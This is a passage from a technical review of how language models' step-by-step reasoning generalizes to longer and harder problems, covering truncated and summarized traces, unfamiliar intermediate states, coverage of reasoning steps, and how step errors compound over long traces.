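Nearly all of the improvement on longer programs comes from rotary position encoding, although it is attributed to state supervision in the paper's abstract. Supervision adds about 2 percentage points. It added more, 8 points, in the widest model that Gokul and Meher trained for folding. None of the models handled larger sheets or grids well, and these need larger states. Predicting the state this way does not feed it back into the bottom layer as text, so the model gets no extra serial computation.

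### Deleting the old text

The experiments so far use states that researchers designed. Reasoning models write ordinary prose with no marked states, and it is less clear whether they can continue from only a short piece of it. Nadgir and colleagues tested this on two Qwen3 models by limiting attention to the question and a window of the most recent tokens. The table gives the window size at which each model kept 75% of its normal accuracy. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

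| Test | Window for the 14-billion model | Window for the 32-billion model | Typical length of correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70 tokens | 40 tokens | about 1,000 tokens or more |
| MATH-500 | 400 tokens | 400 tokens | over 4,000 tokens |
| GPQA-Diamond | 900 tokens | 600 tokens | over 6,000 tokens |

As a control, the smaller model was given the same number of tokens, chosen at random from its earlier reasoning. It kept 0%, 2% and 27% of its accuracy on the three tests. This shows that recent text matters, but the control is weak because a model given scattered words can hardly finish a sentence.

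The window may also let through information from tokens outside it. The vector for a token 400 places back already contains information from the tokens before it. Unless the model recomputes the vectors in the window, content from much earlier can still reach the current step through a series of layers. The inductive scratchpad has to recompute its stored vectors for the same reason.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) remove this possibility in *The Markovian Thinker* by deleting the text. Their method, Delethink, lets a model reason for about 8,000 tokens and then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan), and the last 4,000 tokens. The model processes the remaining text afresh and reasons for another 4,000 tokens, and the cycle repeats. Nobody tells the model what to write in the text that is kept. Reinforcement learning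 rewards correct final answers, so it favors traces that keep the information that later reasoning depends on.

They trained R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model, with up to five such chunks, or 24,000 tokens in total. On competition mathematics, it scored higher than the same model trained in the usual way, with 24,000 tokens and its whole trace in view. The difference was larger when they allowed more tokens than in training. The standard model stopped improving near its training limit, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. It needed as many as 140,000 tokens to solve some problems from the 2025 AIME.

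This fits the idea that a model can continue for much longer if each chunk looks like the ones it trained on. It is weaker evidence that the model can carry out a longer chain of dependent steps. A model with five times as many tokens can also abandon a failed approach and try others, which may explain some of the gain.

Delethink also saves computation. In ordinary reasoning, each new token attends to the whole trace, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. With fixed-size chunks, it grows in proportion to the length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model to reason for 96,000 tokens on average would take 27 months on one H100 processor in the usual way and 7 months with Delethink.

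### Summaries and very long Sudoku searches

A model can write a summary and continue from that alone, instead of keeping the last few thousand tokens. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* analyzes a version in which even the question is lost unless the summary repeats it. The paper proves that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine this way, with each summary holding the contents of the tapes, the machine's internal state and its position on each tape. The length of the text the model has to read then depends on how much memory the computation uses, not on how many steps it takes.

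If a summary takes 1,000 tokens and the model writes one after every ten tokens of work, almost all its output is copying. If it waits too long, the text between summaries becomes long again. The construction avoids both problems by making the amount of work between summaries proportional to the summary's length.

The paper's experiments use Sudoku and a standard search program. The program picks the empty square with the fewest possible digits, tries one of those digits, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Small transformers learned to imitate the program's trace, with a summary of its state after every 512 tokens of work.

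After training only on puzzles that the program could solve in at most 4,096 tokens, a 12-layer model solved 99.96% of 10,000 randomly chosen test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest. Each of those 100 takes between 1 and 9 million tokens and about 2,000 to 17,600 segments, compared with at most eight segments per puzzle in training. Models that kept their whole trace failed on puzzles with traces much longer than those in training.

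This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a step learned on easy problems can solve far harder ones, but it depends on favorable conditions. A hard Sudoku has the same 81 squares as an easy one, so the search takes longer but its state does not grow. The researchers also knew exactly what the state was, because they had the program that produced the traces. The model would need further training to solve a larger grid, since both the summaries and the work on them would change.

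### What an incomplete state loses

Suppose two different histories leave the model with the same question and written state, but call for different next steps. Any rule that reads only the question and the state must give the same output in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. More training can't fix this, because at best it teaches the model which case is more common.

In the Sudoku search, a small omission from the summary can keep the program from ever finishing. If the summary contained the grid but not the digits that had already failed, then after a wrong guess the program would return to exactly the state it was in before guessing. Because it always tries digits in the same order, it would make the same guess again. A model that samples its output at random might eventually escape this loop, but it would waste effort retrying options it had already ruled out.

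If the older text is still visible, as in the list of operations for the equation, the model can in principle recover a lost state by redoing the work. Once the text is gone, the model can redo only the parts that follow from the question. A guess, a choice between two methods or the result of a long search may be impractical to reconstruct.

Aghajohari and colleagues tested for this failure with crosswords, where a solver has to remember the words already found. They ran GPT-OSS 120B and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters under Delethink, without training either model for it. Both did about as well as with their full traces on 7 × 7 puzzles, but worse on 14 × 14 puzzles. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that the grid and the entries can outgrow the text that survives each reset. But the grid has only 196 squares and would fit in a few thousand tokens, so the models may have had enough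 room and failed to copy the words they had found into the text that survived.

The amount of text needed also varies between models. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were about equally accurate whether 1,000 or 7,000 tokens were kept at each reset. The Qwen3 model did better on mathematics and programming when more tokens were kept. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models almost never finished their answers within the token limit. Reinforcement learning with chunks that short improved the smallest model, but it stayed well behind the versions that used chunks of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

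## When hard instances lead to unfamiliar intermediate states

An intermediate state can contain everything the next step needs even if it never appeared in training. Suppose a model learns to add up lists of ten single-digit numbers, writing the running total after each one, so no total in training exceeds 90. On a list of 100 numbers, the correct trace can reach totals like 437, and no training trace contained the step 437 + 8. The rule is the same and the model has the right inputs, but it has to generalize from smaller totals to get the answer.

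In a step-level distribution shift, correct traces of hard problems contain intermediate states that rarely or never appear in correct traces of easy problems. States that a model reaches only through its own mistakes are a separate problem, and so is an unfamiliar number of steps.

### Which tasks produce new states

| Task | State | What only harder instances contain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | one bit | nothing new |
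| Addition by columns from the right | the carry | nothing new |
| Running total | the total so far | larger totals |
| Evaluating nested brackets | the operations waiting for a result | longer lists of waiting operations |
| Search with backtracking | the guesses that are still open | more open guesses at once |

Whether long carries in addition lead to unfamiliar states depends on the format. In 99,999 + 1, a carry runs through every column. A model that works from the right and writes down each carry handles the same case, 9 + 0 + 1, in every column after the first. A column has only 200 possible cases (two digits and a carry of 0 or 1), and short sums can contain all of them. A model that writes the answer from the left has to compute whether a carry will arrive from the far end before it writes the first digit.

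*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tested language models on sums of two three-digit numbers. The models tended to get the hundreds digit right only when the tens column alone determined whether there was a carry into the hundreds. In 231 + 164 it doesn't, because 3 + 6 = 9 and the carry depends on the ones column. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained models on random sums, which rarely contain long carries, and compared writing the ones digit first with writing the digits in the usual order. Models that wrote the ones digit first stayed nearly perfect on carries through up to 20 columns, while accuracy with the usual order fell to 80% at 20 columns.

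Long carries can even be easy. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model scored 96.8% to 100% on problems with a carry through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% on problems whose digits looked likely to produce a long carry but didn't. Carry length is therefore a poor guide to which problems will be unfamiliar to a model.

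Adding more than two numbers makes some states rare, because the carry can then be larger than 1. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers to add two, three or four random numbers below 1,000, then tested them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column. About one in eight random sums of two numbers is of this kind, compared with about one in 9,400 sums of four. The models were still generally accurate, but their accuracy fell as there were more numbers to add, especially on these largest-carry sums.

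### Why average step accuracy misleads

Suppose a model gets a step right 99.9% of the time from a familiar state and 90% of the time from an unfamiliar one, and errors are independent. If all the states in a 50-step problem are familiar, the model solves it with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. If five of the 50 states are unfamiliar, the probability drops to 0.999⁴⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 56%.

| Unfamiliar states among 50 | Chance that every step is correct |
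|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 12% |

Tests on easy problems would hardly reveal this weakness. If one step in 10,000 on those problems starts from an unfamiliar state, the average step accuracy drops from 99.9% to 99.899%, which is about one extra error in every 100,000 steps.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) found a similar concentration of errors in language models doing long addition. Many of the errors occur at columns the paper calls close carries, which make up about 20% of columns in random sums. The paper models the chance of a correct answer as (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of close carries and p is the chance of an error at each. This often matches the observed errors, though not for every language model.

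If p is 5%, a random sum with 75 columns has about 15 close carries, and the model gets it right 46% of the time. Average step accuracy is 99%, which predicts nearly the same success rate, 0.99⁷⁵ or 47%. The average predicts the result well here because the test sum has the usual mix of columns. The model would succeed only 2% of the time if all 75 columns were close carries, and every time if none were.

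This argument doesn't require the errors at different steps to be independent. If an answer is wrong, some step was the first to go wrong, and that step started from a correct state. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each measured on correct states. For the problem with five unfamiliar states, the sum is 45 × 0.1% + 5 × 10% = 54.5%, so the model succeeds at least 45.5% of the time.

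Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, use this first-error argument to bound the error on tasks for which the model was trained only on single steps, not complete traces. Their bound is the sum of the step errors, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of tokens in each step but not on the number of steps. When the training states and the target states have different distributions, they add a discrepancy term for each step, equal to the largest difference any model in the class could have between its errors on the two distributions.

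For a flexible network, the discrepancy can be large whenever hard problems lead to states missing from training, because some setting of the weights is right on every training state and wrong on the missing ones. The bound then no longer guarantees success, but it doesn't show that training would produce those weights. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. It first assumes that each step at test time follows the same distribution as in pretraining, even if the sequence of steps is new, and then allows the distribution of each step to differ by a limited amount.

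### When short traces contain every step of long ones

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small transformer learned to follow links along a chain of 12 nodes. It trained only on problems that needed at most four steps, then solved all the test problems, including those that needed 11. Following a link is the same operation anywhere in the chain, so a model can learn everything it needs for long problems from short ones.

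Nadgir and colleagues describe this kind of coverage with a graph. They assume that the last c tokens determine which tokens may come next. Each node is a context of c tokens, and each edge is a transition to the next context. For example, with c = 2, writing 8 leads from the context (3, 5) to (5, 8). A complete trace is a path from a start context to an answer context. The graph has no loops, so every path ends.

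Training covers a path if each of its edges appears somewhere in the training data, even if the edges come from different traces. Nadgir and colleagues prove that if we draw training paths uniformly at random from all paths, we need at most |E|/ε of them in expectation to cover a fraction 1 − ε of all paths, where |E| is the number of edges.

To prove the bound, suppose a share p of all paths uses a certain edge. After t samples, the chance that this edge is still missing is (1 − p)ᵗ, and if it is missing, a share p of the paths is uncovered. Adding p(1 − p)ᵗ over all t gives 1 for any p > 0. Each edge therefore contributes at most 1 to the total, so the total is at most |E|, and Markov's inequality gives the bound |E|/ε.

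A graph can have far more paths than edges. For example, a vocabulary could have 20 tokens, with contexts of two tokens and at most two start contexts and two answer contexts. For one way of constructing the graph, the formulas of Nadgir and colleagues then give at most 4,200 edges and at least 601 million paths. On average, 84,000 random paths or fewer are enough to cover 95% of the edges.

Another of their theorems shows that, in the same construction, paths of at most 2c + 1 steps are enough to cover every edge. A path through a given edge needs at most c steps to write the tokens of the context before it, one step to take the edge, and at most c more to reach an answer. In the example, paths of five steps or fewer cover every edge, while the longest path has at least 34 steps.

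For the length theorem, Nadgir and colleagues assume that contexts are ranked by the sum of their token values, with a rule for breaking ties, and that every transition goes to a higher rank. They also assume few start and answer contexts. The theorem shows that a set of short covering paths exists, but a real collection of easy problems may not contain them. The bound on the number of samples doesn't rule this out, because it assumes samples from paths of every length.

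Coverage can fail for the running total. If the total starts at 0 and each step adds one digit, reaching 437 takes at least 49 steps, so no short trace that starts at 0 contains 437 + 8. In Nadgir and colleagues' graph, by contrast, a path can get from a start to any context within c steps. We could restore coverage by starting some short problems at large totals, or by splitting each addition into columns so that large totals use the same digit operations as small ones.

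Nadgir and colleagues also trained transformers with about 800,000 parameters on paths through such graphs. The number of training paths the models needed to learn 95% of all paths grew in proportion to the number of edges, at about seven per edge. In the most extreme case, the training data contained only about one in every 10¹¹ possible paths. This is strong evidence that the models combined transitions they had seen in different training paths.

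However, the standard for counting a path as learned was lenient. A model only had to give the path more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely. A separate test required the model to put less than 5% probability on invalid tokens, but a 5% error rate at each token would still put at least one invalid token in most 30-token traces.

Models trained only on short paths also gave substantial probability to much longer ones. But the training length they needed grew in proportion to the longest path in the graph, whereas the theoretical limit of 2c + 1 doesn't grow with it. These experiments used random orderings of the contexts, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

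Nadgir and colleagues also disguised the repeated steps by dividing each path into blocks and renaming the tokens differently in each block, with the same renaming for every path. The underlying transitions were unchanged, so a model that discovered the renaming would have needed no more data than before. But the amount of data needed depended on the larger number of transitions visible in the renamed text, so these small models, at least, treated a step as familiar only if its tokens looked the same.

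### Making every case checkable

The recursive programs of Cai and colleagues reset the network's memory at each call, and the network sees only a small part of the problem at each step. The number of cases is therefore finite, so the researchers could test them all. They listed every sequence of inputs the network can receive within one call, then constructed problems that produce all of them. If the network takes every step correctly on these problems, it is correct on every valid problem of any size.

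For addition, this required 20,181 test problems. Most of them come from the 20,000 combinations of digits and incoming carry in two neighboring columns. Sorting the vertices of a graph so that every edge points forward required 73 test graphs, and quicksort required one array of ten numbers. The trained networks passed all these tests.

The training sets were also small, with only four traces for quicksort. The table compares networks trained on recursive traces with networks trained on ordinary ones, using 30 random arrays of each length.

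| Task | Array length in training | Array length in test | Ordinary traces | Recursive traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | up to 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | up to 2 | 90 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 5 | 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 5 | 30 | 3.3% | 100% |

Both versions could add numbers of up to 5,000 digits after training on 200 traces, though only the recursive one came with a proof. Cai and colleagues then trained both on just five sums of one-digit numbers. Only the recursive network could add long numbers made up of those five column sums. Resetting the memory made a column look the same whatever came before it.

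The choice of the network's input was just as important. Cai and colleagues removed details that the correct step doesn't use. For bubble sort, they replaced the two numbers being compared with a single bit showing which was larger, because the original version had far too many cases to check easily. For graphs, they hid the vertex numbers, because a larger graph would contain numbers that never occurred in training.

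This kind of proof is much harder for a language model that reads ordinary text, because the next step might depend on any part of the text. Cai and colleagues note that even in their framework, inputs such as handwritten digits or speech could have too many cases to list, or infinitely many.

### Failures on unseen combinations

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported an influential negative result in *Faith and Fate*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on worked traces for multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem about lists of numbers. The model was almost perfect on problems like those in training, but failed entirely on problems with more dependent steps or more intermediate results to track in parallel.

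To find out why, Dziri and colleagues searched the training data for the whole computation leading to each intermediate result. These computations had appeared in training much more often when the model got a test problem right than when it got one wrong. They concluded that the model was matching familiar subproblems rather than applying a general procedure. When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size absent from training, 82.3% of its correct answers followed a trace with at least one error.

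The link between familiarity and accuracy is only a correlation. Common computations may also be easier, for example because they contain many zeros. The failure also doesn't show a general limit on transformers. Hou and colleagues later trained much smaller transformers that could multiply numbers twice as long as those in training. These models used traces that repeated most of the problem on every line, so the format of the steps clearly matters too.

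Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, controlled what was familiar to their models by training them from scratch on an artificial task. The task uses two operations on strings of letters. One, called "replace" here, moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, "rotate", moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

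| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace–replace, replace–rotate, rotate–replace | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace–rotate, rotate–replace, rotate–rotate | replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace–rotate | rotate–replace | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the model followed the order it learned in training. The order doesn't affect the final string, so the answer was right even though the intermediate string was wrong.

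Training for the first two rows included both operations in both positions but left out some combinations, which is why covering each step seems not to have been enough. In the first row, every training problem that began with "rotate" continued with "replace", so a model could solve them all by always replacing after rotating, without following the instruction in the prompt. The second row has the same gap with the operations exchanged, and Zhao and colleagues report that the models did continue with the operation they had seen in training. When the researchers added the missing kind of problem as about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, the models quickly learned it.

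Zhao and colleagues also took models trained only on "replace–replace" and tested them on problems containing "rotate". None of the traces was completely correct, which is unsurprising because nothing in the training data showed what "rotate" does.

One theorem bounds the error on test problems by the training error, plus 2B times the difference between the training and test distributions, plus a statistical term, where B is the largest possible loss. If no test problem could occur in training, the difference is 1 and the bound exceeds B, so it rules nothing out. This happens even for parity on longer strings, where every update is familiar. A measure of the distance between whole problems therefore can't distinguish easy transfer from impossible transfer.

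Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, prove that a gap in the training data can also make a trace less useful. They return to Kim and Suzuki's transformer for parity, where the rule for combining two bits is built in and training only has to find which two tokens to combine on each line. In a share of the training strings, all the relevant bits are equal. This helps a model that answers directly, because those bits stand out from the random ones. A model trained on traces does worse as this share grows and fails when it reaches 100%, because any two relevant bits then have the product 1 and the trace doesn't show which pair belongs on which line. Yin and colleagues also show that the share of incorrect traces that training can tolerate shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of relevant bits.

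### What happens with more varied training

Liang and colleagues got much better results than Zhao and colleagues on a similar task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open pretrained model, to apply five operations to sequences of six symbols. At every step, the trace included the current sequence and the remaining operations. Each training set in the table contained about 5,000 steps.

| Training problems | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
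|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

The model trained on three-step problems clearly reused what it had learned, but its accuracy per step did not stay constant. If it had, 99.3% accuracy on three-step problems would imply about 98% on nine-step problems. One possible reason is that some operations change the length of the sequence, so applying many of them can produce sequences unlike any in training. Longer traces may also cause other kinds of error, and final accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which kind occurred.

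In another experiment, Liang and colleagues removed one operation from all the multi-step training problems but kept it in the one-step problems. Accuracy on nine-step tests ranged from 66.7% when they removed "duplicate" to 87.1% when they removed "reverse". Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found near-total failure. Removing "duplicate" lowered accuracy the most, which fits the explanation based on sequence length, because the model then had less practice on sequences that earlier duplications had lengthened.

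Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond In-Distribution Success* that a chain of thought turns an unfamiliar problem into familiar subproblems. They tested this on counting paths through a series of allowed and forbidden positions, finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and recovering equations from examples.

| Task | Model | Direct answers, familiar → new sizes | Chain of thought, familiar → new sizes |
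|---|---|---|---|
| Path counting | trained from scratch | 83% → 21% | 100% → 81% |
| Increasing subsequence | trained from scratch | 97% → 14% | 99.5% → 75% |
| Equations, first test | pretrained Phi-3.5-mini | 39% → 2% | 100% → 95.9% |
| Equations, second test | pretrained Phi-3.5-mini | 49% → 12.6% | 95% → 90.5% |

Even with 10 million training examples, models that answered directly reached only about 30% accuracy on new sizes in the two tasks where models were trained from scratch. Leaving random steps out of the training traces also weakened transfer, because the model then had to take larger steps that the new problems did not share with the old ones.

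However, the new sizes in the first two tasks were between the training sizes. For path counting, Wang and colleagues trained on 20 and 40 positions and tested on 30. The experiment shows that traces help with unfamiliar problems, but not that they help with problems harder than any in training.

### How much small models show about large ones

Many researchers would object that we can learn little about large pretrained models from experiments like those of Zhao and colleagues. A model that has seen only two operations can fit its data with the rule "after rotating, always replace". Most rules of this kind would not fit the data of a model trained on a large part of the internet, because it has seen instructions combined in so many ways. It has also seen many more numbers, nested expressions and partly finished searches, so fewer states will be new to it.

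Zhao and colleagues tried to answer this by fine-tuning pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and found similar trends. But they chose artificial data on which the models initially gave random answers, so the results show that narrow fine-tuning on a new task can fail to transfer, not that pretrained models fail when they combine steps they already know. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial task may miss much of the richness of natural language, and that outsiders can't measure how much a test differs from the secret training data of commercial models.

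The experiments with Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini support the objection, since both models transferred well after fine-tuning on traces. But these experiments don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because their tasks and formats also differed from those used with models trained from scratch. Pretrained models also still have weak cases. In *AI-rithmetic*, their errors cluster at particular columns of an operation that surely appeared many times in their training data. The small experiments show that missing steps can break a long trace, but finding out how often this happens in a large model requires testing that model.

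### How to test for a step-level shift

Final-answer accuracy is a poor test, because one early error can make every later state wrong. It is better to give the model a correct trace up to some point and score only its next step. Dziri and colleagues made a similar distinction, calling an error local if a step had correct inputs but a wrong result, and counting errors inherited from earlier results separately.

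Next, we group the steps by how familiar their inputs are. In an artificial task, we can count how often each combination of state and input occurred in training. When we don't know a pretrained model's training data, we have to estimate familiarity from substitutes, such as the size of the numbers or the depth of nesting. The results on carries show that these substitutes can be misleading, because long carries look difficult but turned out to be easy.

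Unfamiliar states tend to occur late in long traces, so simply comparing accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar states would confuse the effect of unfamiliarity with that of length. It helps to also test familiar states that follow a long correct trace and unfamiliar states near the start of a short one. If accuracy is low for unfamiliar states at every position, their unfamiliarity is the likely cause. If accuracy is low late in the trace even for familiar states, the model probably has trouble finding its inputs in the longer text.

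Such a test doesn't need many examples. In 50 steps, we would expect 0.05 errors at 99.9% accuracy and five at 90%. An average over easy problems would need a far larger sample to show the same difference.

We can then estimate the success rate on hard problems by multiplying the accuracies of the steps they contain, as in the 50-step example. If the model does much worse than this estimate when it writes the whole trace itself, something other than unfamiliar states must be contributing to the errors. Another check is to train on a few examples of the unfamiliar steps, as Zhao and colleagues did, and see whether accuracy on the hard problems recovers.

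For some hard problems, nobody has a correct trace to take the prefixes from. We may still be able to construct short problems that start in the kinds of states a long solution would reach. For example, we can check the answer to 437 + 8 without adding up the hundred numbers that might lead to that step.

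## How step errors accumulate over a long trace

A model occasionally gets a step wrong, even from a familiar state. An error rate of one in a thousand hardly matters on a ten-step problem, but on a 1,000-step problem the model makes one error on average.

### The compounding formula

Suppose each step is correct with the same probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake. The chance that two steps are both correct is then p × p, and the chance that all T steps are correct is pᵀ. To find the horizon for a success rate s, we solve pᵀ = s by taking logarithms. This gives T ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

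T = ln(s) / ln(p).

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon (the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error) is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% shrinks the horizon to about 1/69 of its length, whatever the model's step accuracy.

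Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" that if every token has a fixed chance of being wrong, the chance that a whole text is correct falls exponentially toward zero as the text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1% error rate per token, at which a 100-token text is correct only 37% of the time. If LeCun is right, the error rate that remains after a model learns a step on easy problems limits how many times it can reliably repeat that step.

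*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to reach a more optimistic conclusion. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer. Doubling the 50% horizon from 64 steps to 128 requires raising step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%, and doubling it again to 256 requires raising it to 99.7%. A test of single steps would therefore show progress slowing down while the horizon kept doubling. LeCun's conclusion still holds for any fixed p below 1, so the disagreement is about how far error rates can fall and whether models can repair their mistakes.

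### Unequal steps, clustered errors and repairs

Arbuzov and colleagues object that most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from nearby words. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens depended noticeably on distant context. Suppose 90 tokens in a 1,000-token text each have a 1% error rate and the rest are always right. The whole text is then correct 40% of the time, whereas a 1% error rate on every token would give 0.004%.

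But if the number of difficult tokens grows in proportion to length, this only slows the exponential decline. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number grows more slowly than length and may even stop growing, but they acknowledge nobody has measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark. Their suggestion is more plausible for an essay than for a parity trace, where every added bit requires another correct update. Steps in a long calculation can still differ in difficulty. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors on long puzzles are concentrated in a few hard steps.

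Errors can also cluster in particular problems. Suppose a model has 99.9% step accuracy on half the problems and 99% on the other half. If its step accuracy were the average, 99.45%, on every problem, it would solve 0.4% of 1,000-step problems. It would actually solve 18%, because it would solve 37% of the first half and almost none of the second.

The formula also leaves out repairs. If a model caught and fixed nine out of ten errors without introducing new ones, its horizon would be ten times longer. Even without repairs, the chance of a correct answer can be higher than pᵀ, the chance that every step is correct. In parity, for example, a second wrong update cancels the first. With 99.9% step accuracy, a 1,000-step trace has no wrong updates 37% of the time, but its final state is right 57% of the time.

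### When one mistake leads to more

A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Teacher forcing gives a model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which researchers call exposure bias. This resembles an older problem in imitation learning, where a learner is trained to predict what an expert would do in each situation. For example, a car that learns from a good driver sees few examples of how to get back onto the road.

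*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how many mistakes a learner can make when it imitates an expert over T steps. Let εₜ be the learner's error rate at step t in the situations the expert reaches, and let ε be the average of εₜ over all T steps. The chance that the learner first goes wrong at step t is at most εₜ. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, which adds at most T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε.

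Some tasks really do show this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example of sequence prediction in which the expected number of wrong outputs is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2.

Running parity gives exactly this number if each update is wrong with probability ε. With ε = 0.001, the numbers are as follows.

| Steps | Expected wrong updates | Expected wrong states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
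| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of wrong states by about 87. The growth then slows, because at most half the states are wrong on average. The quadratic bound applies to the total number of wrong steps. If only the final answer matters, the chance of failure is at most Tε, by the first-error argument.

Parity also shows that errors can spread in two ways. The model can apply the correct update to a wrong state, which passes the error on, or the wrong state can lead it to make new errors. More practice with its own mistakes would help the model avoid making new errors, but would not necessarily stop it from passing on earlier ones.

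Ross and colleagues provide that practice with an algorithm called DAgger. It first trains a learner on the expert's demonstrations. Then, over many rounds, the learner acts, the expert labels the correct action in every situation the learner reached, and the algorithm retrains the learner on all the examples so far. If the final learner has error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward.

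A driver can steer back onto the road within a few steps, so u is small and the total error grows only in proportion to T. In parity, an expert who just applies the correct update to a wrong state never recovers, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves more generally that asking the expert for labels during training cannot improve on plain imitation in the worst case. For written reasoning, DAgger also needs an expert that can supply the correct next step after a mistake. A program can do this for arithmetic, but there may be no such expert for problems that nobody can solve.

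### When the quadratic penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that learning from an expert's demonstrations doesn't always carry a quadratic penalty. They assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation and that the expert's rule is among the learner's candidate rules. The learner minimizes log loss, the standard training objective for language models, which penalizes giving the correct action a low probability. The table shows how their bounds on the learner's cost depend on the number of steps T and the number of training traces n. N is the number of candidate rules, or the largest number for any one step if each step has its own rule.

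| What counts as a cost | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed cost for a failed trace | ln(N)/n | T ln(N)/n |
| Every wrong step | T ln(N)/n | T² ln(N)/n |

To see why the first column holds, suppose a candidate rule disagrees with the expert somewhere on a share δ of traces. The chance that none of n training traces reveals this is (1 − δ)ⁿ. Rules that still fit all n traces therefore probably have δ of at most about ln(N)/n. This bound doesn't depend on trace length, because when traces are longer there are also more chances to expose a wrong rule in training. A learner that goes wrong on a share δ of traces makes at most δT mistakes per trace on average, so the second row grows only linearly with T.

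Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. When they kept the total reward on the same scale, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. In simplified experiments on language generation, performance also largely did not depend on length, though the results were more mixed.

Like the earlier results on the number of examples, this one assumes that training traces are as long as test traces, so it does not guarantee easy-to-hard generalization. If the expert instead chooses among several actions at random, as people do when they write the same solution in different ways, Foster and colleagues prove that the performance lost to wrong steps can again grow with the square of T.

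### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running sum. For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the sum goes from 0 to 88 and then to 57. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. They told the models to answer without writing reasoning.

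All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A constant step accuracy of 95.5% would keep about half the runs free of mistakes for 15 turns, so accuracy must have fallen after the first step. In both families, larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, even though they had little room to improve on the first step.

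Models were almost perfect over many turns when they only looked up numbers or only added two given numbers, so the individual operations were not the problem. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running sum. The full task, which combines lookup with the running sum, was harder still.

Sinha and colleagues measured turn accuracy by checking each update against the model's previous answer, even if that answer was wrong, so an inherited error didn't count as a new one. Turn accuracy still fell as the conversation continued. The growing text may have made the task harder, or the model's earlier mistakes may have made new ones more likely.

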